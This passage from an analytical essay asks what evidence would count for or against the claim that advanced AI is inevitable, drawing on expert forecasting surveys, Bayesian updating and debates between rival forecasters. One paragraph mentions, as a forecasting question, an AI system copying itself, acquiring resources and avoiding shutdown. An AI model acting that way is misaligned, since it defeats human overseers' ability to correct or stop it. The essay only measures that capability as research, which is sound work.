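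None of these proposals is law, and the White House has objected to the general approach. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks is content for companies to slow down voluntarily, but wants them held liable for harmful products instead of having to get government approval. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works badly for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

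Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI devise the solution, because they could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside his own company. But in September, White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found that major developers backed Amodei's general call to slow down. A general slowdown is easier to agree on than rules that affect some companies more than others.

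Rivalry with China is the hardest objection to slowing AI to answer. If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones could catch up, and Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Borretti replies that Chinese leaders don't want to lose control of AI either, so both sides have reason to cooperate. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. The two governments have already agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but sharing information about accidents requires little of either side. Under Amodei's plan, an agreement to slow down would mean that China had to accept limits while the United States kept the better chips. China has long objected to the export controls and would probably want them relaxed in return, which would reduce the American lead they are meant to protect.

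## What would count as evidence against inevitability

No event in the next few years could refute the claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually. If progress stalls, a believer can call it a delay, and if governments ban large training runs, the believer can predict that the ban will fail. The claim might still be true. But a result can raise our confidence in a claim only if the opposite result would have lowered it, so anyone who would dismiss every setback as a delay can't count new successes as support.

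To make the claim of inevitability testable, its supporters have to say which ability they mean, how to measure it and when they expect it. They also have to say in advance which results would make them less confident.

### Adding a date and a definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

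Multiplying these figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by year t, and AGI has not arrived by then, the chance that it will still arrive before 2100 is

(0.8 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

| If AGI has not arrived by | Chance that it arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 75% |
| 2050 | 67% |
| 2065 | 50% |

Combining medians like this is only approximate, but it shows how time passing without AGI can be evidence against a dated forecast. If someone is certain that AGI will arrive one day, the 0.8 becomes 1 and their estimate stays at 100% however long it takes.

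Some forecasting methods assume that advanced AI will eventually arrive. In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. But the curves they fitted to the answers must eventually reach 100%, and they acknowledge that some respondents may think such machines will never exist. The survey is therefore much better evidence of when researchers expect these machines than of whether they consider them certain.

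One advantage of these curves is that they give a probability for every date. If a forecaster predicts an event by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast counts as a failure under yes-or-no scoring. Scoring the full curve gives credit for being close, but still penalises a forecaster whose event arrives decades late.

The definition of AGI in a forecast matters as much as the date. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system that beat the median worker but not the best tenth could meet Zhang and colleagues' definition and fail LEAP's. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another of the panel's questions because its "slow progress" scenario already assumed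 contested advances, so people who expected less progress may have had no answer that fitted their view.

### Criteria for each premise

The inevitability argument fails if any of its five premises is false, and different results bear on each premise. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and others would work if both sides agreed on them in advance.

| Premise | Result that should lower confidence in it |
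|---|---|
| 1. General methods have repeatedly overtaken specialised ones | In a set of fields chosen without regard to the winner, specialised methods are still ahead in most |
| 2. General methods keep improving with compute | In most of ten fields named in advance, the specialised method's lead holds or grows while both methods get 100 times more compute |
| 3. Compute and research effort keep growing | Compute for the largest training runs grows less than 1.5-fold a year for two years, and faster progress in algorithms doesn't make up for it |
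| 4. Improvement reaches advanced AI before levelling off | Training compute grows tenfold, but ability on a fixed set of hard tasks barely changes |
| 5. No realistic human choices would prevent it | Leading countries verifiably give up a more capable and profitable AI system for ten years |

A test of premise 2 has to measure whether the gap between general and specialised methods is shrinking, not just which is ahead, because a general method that will eventually win can trail badly for years. It would be good evidence against the premise if specialised methods held their lead as compute grew, while a steadily shrinking lead would support it.

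Premise 3 fails only if the inputs stop growing and nothing replaces them. If companies stopped buying more chips but AI researchers found better algorithms quickly enough, effective compute would keep growing.

Premise 4 can be tested only if compute keeps rising, because otherwise a stall in ability might only reflect a stall in spending. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times the training compute should lengthen the time horizon almost threefold. If the horizon grew by less than half with that increase at several leading companies, it would clearly fall short of the prediction. The tasks would have to stay the same throughout, since changing them can shift the measured horizon by half or more. They should also include work that needs judgement and be hard enough that today's systems fail most of them.

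The best evidence against premise 5 would be an agreement that outside inspectors could verify and that held even though breaking it would bring large gains. Without inspection, countries might be cheating, and their restraint would show little if they weren't strongly tempted to break the agreement. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies expected to resume. Ten years of restraint would be hard to reconcile with the view that competition always overcomes it, though it would not prove that people can prevent advanced AI permanently. If a well-verified agreement collapsed as soon as one country saw an advantage in breaking it, confidence in premise 5 should rise.

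If AI capabilities stalled while compute kept rising, that would be evidence against continued progress, whatever governments did. A treaty that stopped AI development would be evidence only against the claim that nobody can stop it, because further progress might still be technically feasible. If compute stopped growing because engineers could no longer improve chips, that would be evidence against continued progress. If it stopped growing because voters blocked new data centres, that would also be evidence that people can slow AI when they choose to.

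Similarly, higher test scores do not show that an agreement would fail. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The forecast's technical predictions held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. A forecaster's good record on AI's abilities is therefore a weak reason to trust their view of what governments will do.

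Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A treaty that stopped development would therefore not show that their technical forecast was wrong. But they would need to say beforehand how long a slowdown has to last to count as substantial, because otherwise they could blame a missed forecast on any brief pause.

### How much a result should change our minds

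Suppose we consider two hypotheses equally likely: that the present trend in AI's abilities continues, and that it levels off within two years. An on-trend result has a probability of 0.9 if the trend continues and 0.7 if it is about to level off. The second figure is high because growth that will soon level off can look normal for a while. Bayes' rule tells us how to update the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result if trend continues) / P(result if it levels off).

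Each on-trend result multiplies the odds that the trend will continue by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Five independent ones multiply the odds by about 3.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 78%. A miss has a probability of 0.1 if the trend will continue and 0.3 if it won't, so it divides the odds by three. One miss after the five hits lowers the probability to 54%.

A miss is stronger evidence than a hit because both hypotheses predict mostly hits. It takes more than four hits to offset one miss. This doesn't bias the test against the trend, because misses are also rarer. A hit raises a 50% probability to 56%, and a miss lowers it to 25%. Hits have an overall probability of 0.8, so the expected probability after the result is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 25%, or 50%, the same as before.

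Real results are rarely independent. One new model may set records on five benchmarks at once, and developers often train for the kinds of task the benchmarks contain. If the five results had to succeed or fail together, they would count as one and the probability would rise only to 56%, or to 62% if they were worth two independent results.

Faulty tests also weaken the evidence from a miss. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of being broken in a way that produces a miss whatever the AI system can do. The probability of a miss is 0.19 if the trend continues and 0.37 if it levels off, so a miss roughly halves the odds that the trend continues. After five hits, one miss would leave a 64% chance that the trend continues, rather than 54%. Defenders of the trend can fairly ask whether a disappointing test was sound, as long as they check the successful ones just as carefully.

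The example doesn't account for results well above the trend, although METR's time horizon has grown faster than the seven-month doubling time implied. Including them would require a third hypothesis, in which progress speeds up. Even if we were certain that the trend would last two more years, we still wouldn't know whether it would reach advanced AI.

A test is more informative when the probability of its result differs more between the hypotheses. If an on-trend result had a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under the other, observing it once would raise the probability of the first from 50% to 75%. If the result were equally likely under both, observing it would change neither probability.

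### Asking opponents to choose the tests

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such tests through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people spent April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Eleven were concerned about AI, and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical.

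The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. With the organisers, they generated about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four.

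Neither group changed its forecasts much. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and about many of its abilities were weak cruxes.

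Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change forecasts a lot on average, not only in an improbable case. To show how strong the best questions were, they describe a concerned participant who starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to one such question will be yes. If it is, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it isn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average forecast is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). A list of evidence against inevitability needs questions like this one, because an event that would be decisive but almost certainly won't happen is of little use.

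The project was about the danger of AI, but it also asked participants about the arrival of advanced AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. At the median, both groups therefore considered such AI likely but not certain. This agreement did not extend to when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, for which the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

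### Scoring the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute had already held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

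This one surprise should count for more than the five on-trend results in the Bayesian example. The experts thought it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups' views of AI equally should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1. However, forecasters who did well on the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, did not tend towards any particular view of long-term risk. The same people had expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about all progress. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

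LEAP repeats this kind of test more often. In its spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panel members have changed their views slightly. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

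Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65% of the pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Giving new dates that can also prove wrong is a better response to a missed prediction than calling it a delay.

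### Two rival views of the next few years

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, three researchers with very different expectations about AI looked for a near-term prediction on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two camps agreed on instead. Both thought AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website in late 2029. They also expected that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029.

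Near-perfect benchmark scores can't settle this dispute, because both sides predicted them. The joint statement included a promise to develop measures that would distinguish the two views. One related project is CRUX, in which 17 researchers with a range of expectations give AI agents long, real-world tasks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the project's first agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Such trials are closer to real work than benchmarks are, but each is a single case. They would test the rival views much better if each side recorded its estimate of the agent's chance of success beforehand.

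A sharper disagreement may have appeared since. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted slow change over decades and acknowledges that it gave no probabilities. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor put the chance of such a system by the end of 2027 at 10%, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70%. Its arrival would then multiply the odds in favour of *AI 2027*'s view by seven, and its absence would divide them by three. These figures are hypothetical, but if both sides published their own, 2027 would be a real test of their views.

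80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports Cotra's view that the most flexible forecasting tool available may be to record people's predictions and reasoning, then check who was right. It adds that companies may not want to share data on how much AI speeds up their work, which is the evidence most needed to resolve this dispute.

### Sceptics and moving goals

Sceptics can avoid refutation in the same way as believers. "AI will hit a wall" is no more testable than "AI will get there in the end", and a sceptic who names a new essential ability each time AI acquires the last one has not made a prediction.

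Mathematics offers a recent example. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, and counts this among his worst misses. He recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus made a clear claim that turned out to be wrong, and anyone who shared his view should now be less confident in their other doubts about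 AI's abilities, even if they still think mathematics is a special case.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this reasoning would rule out almost any invention. Nobody could have specified in advance the steps of the new mathematical proofs that AI has found. Hattiangadi's point is a fair reason to doubt a precise date, but it gives no reason to expect that smarter-than-human AI won't arrive by then.

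Changing the goal is reasonable if a test turns out to measure less than people thought, but it is more convincing when sceptics explain the problem beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan did this for benchmarks when they wrote in the joint statement that high scores would not show that AI could replace software engineers, so they can say the same after AI gets those scores. They have also declined support they didn't think they had earned. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who counted this in their favour might have misunderstood the thesis.

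Both have named results that would count against their view. In the joint statement, they accept that it will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. METR has evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so it is important to specify how large a discontinuity would have to be. One possible threshold is AI progress staying at twice its earlier pace for two years while the compute available for training and experiments stays flat. If that happened, Narayanan would have good reason to give up the framework. If AI's contribution instead faded as soon as compute stopped growing, those who expect an intelligence explosion would have to lower their own estimates.
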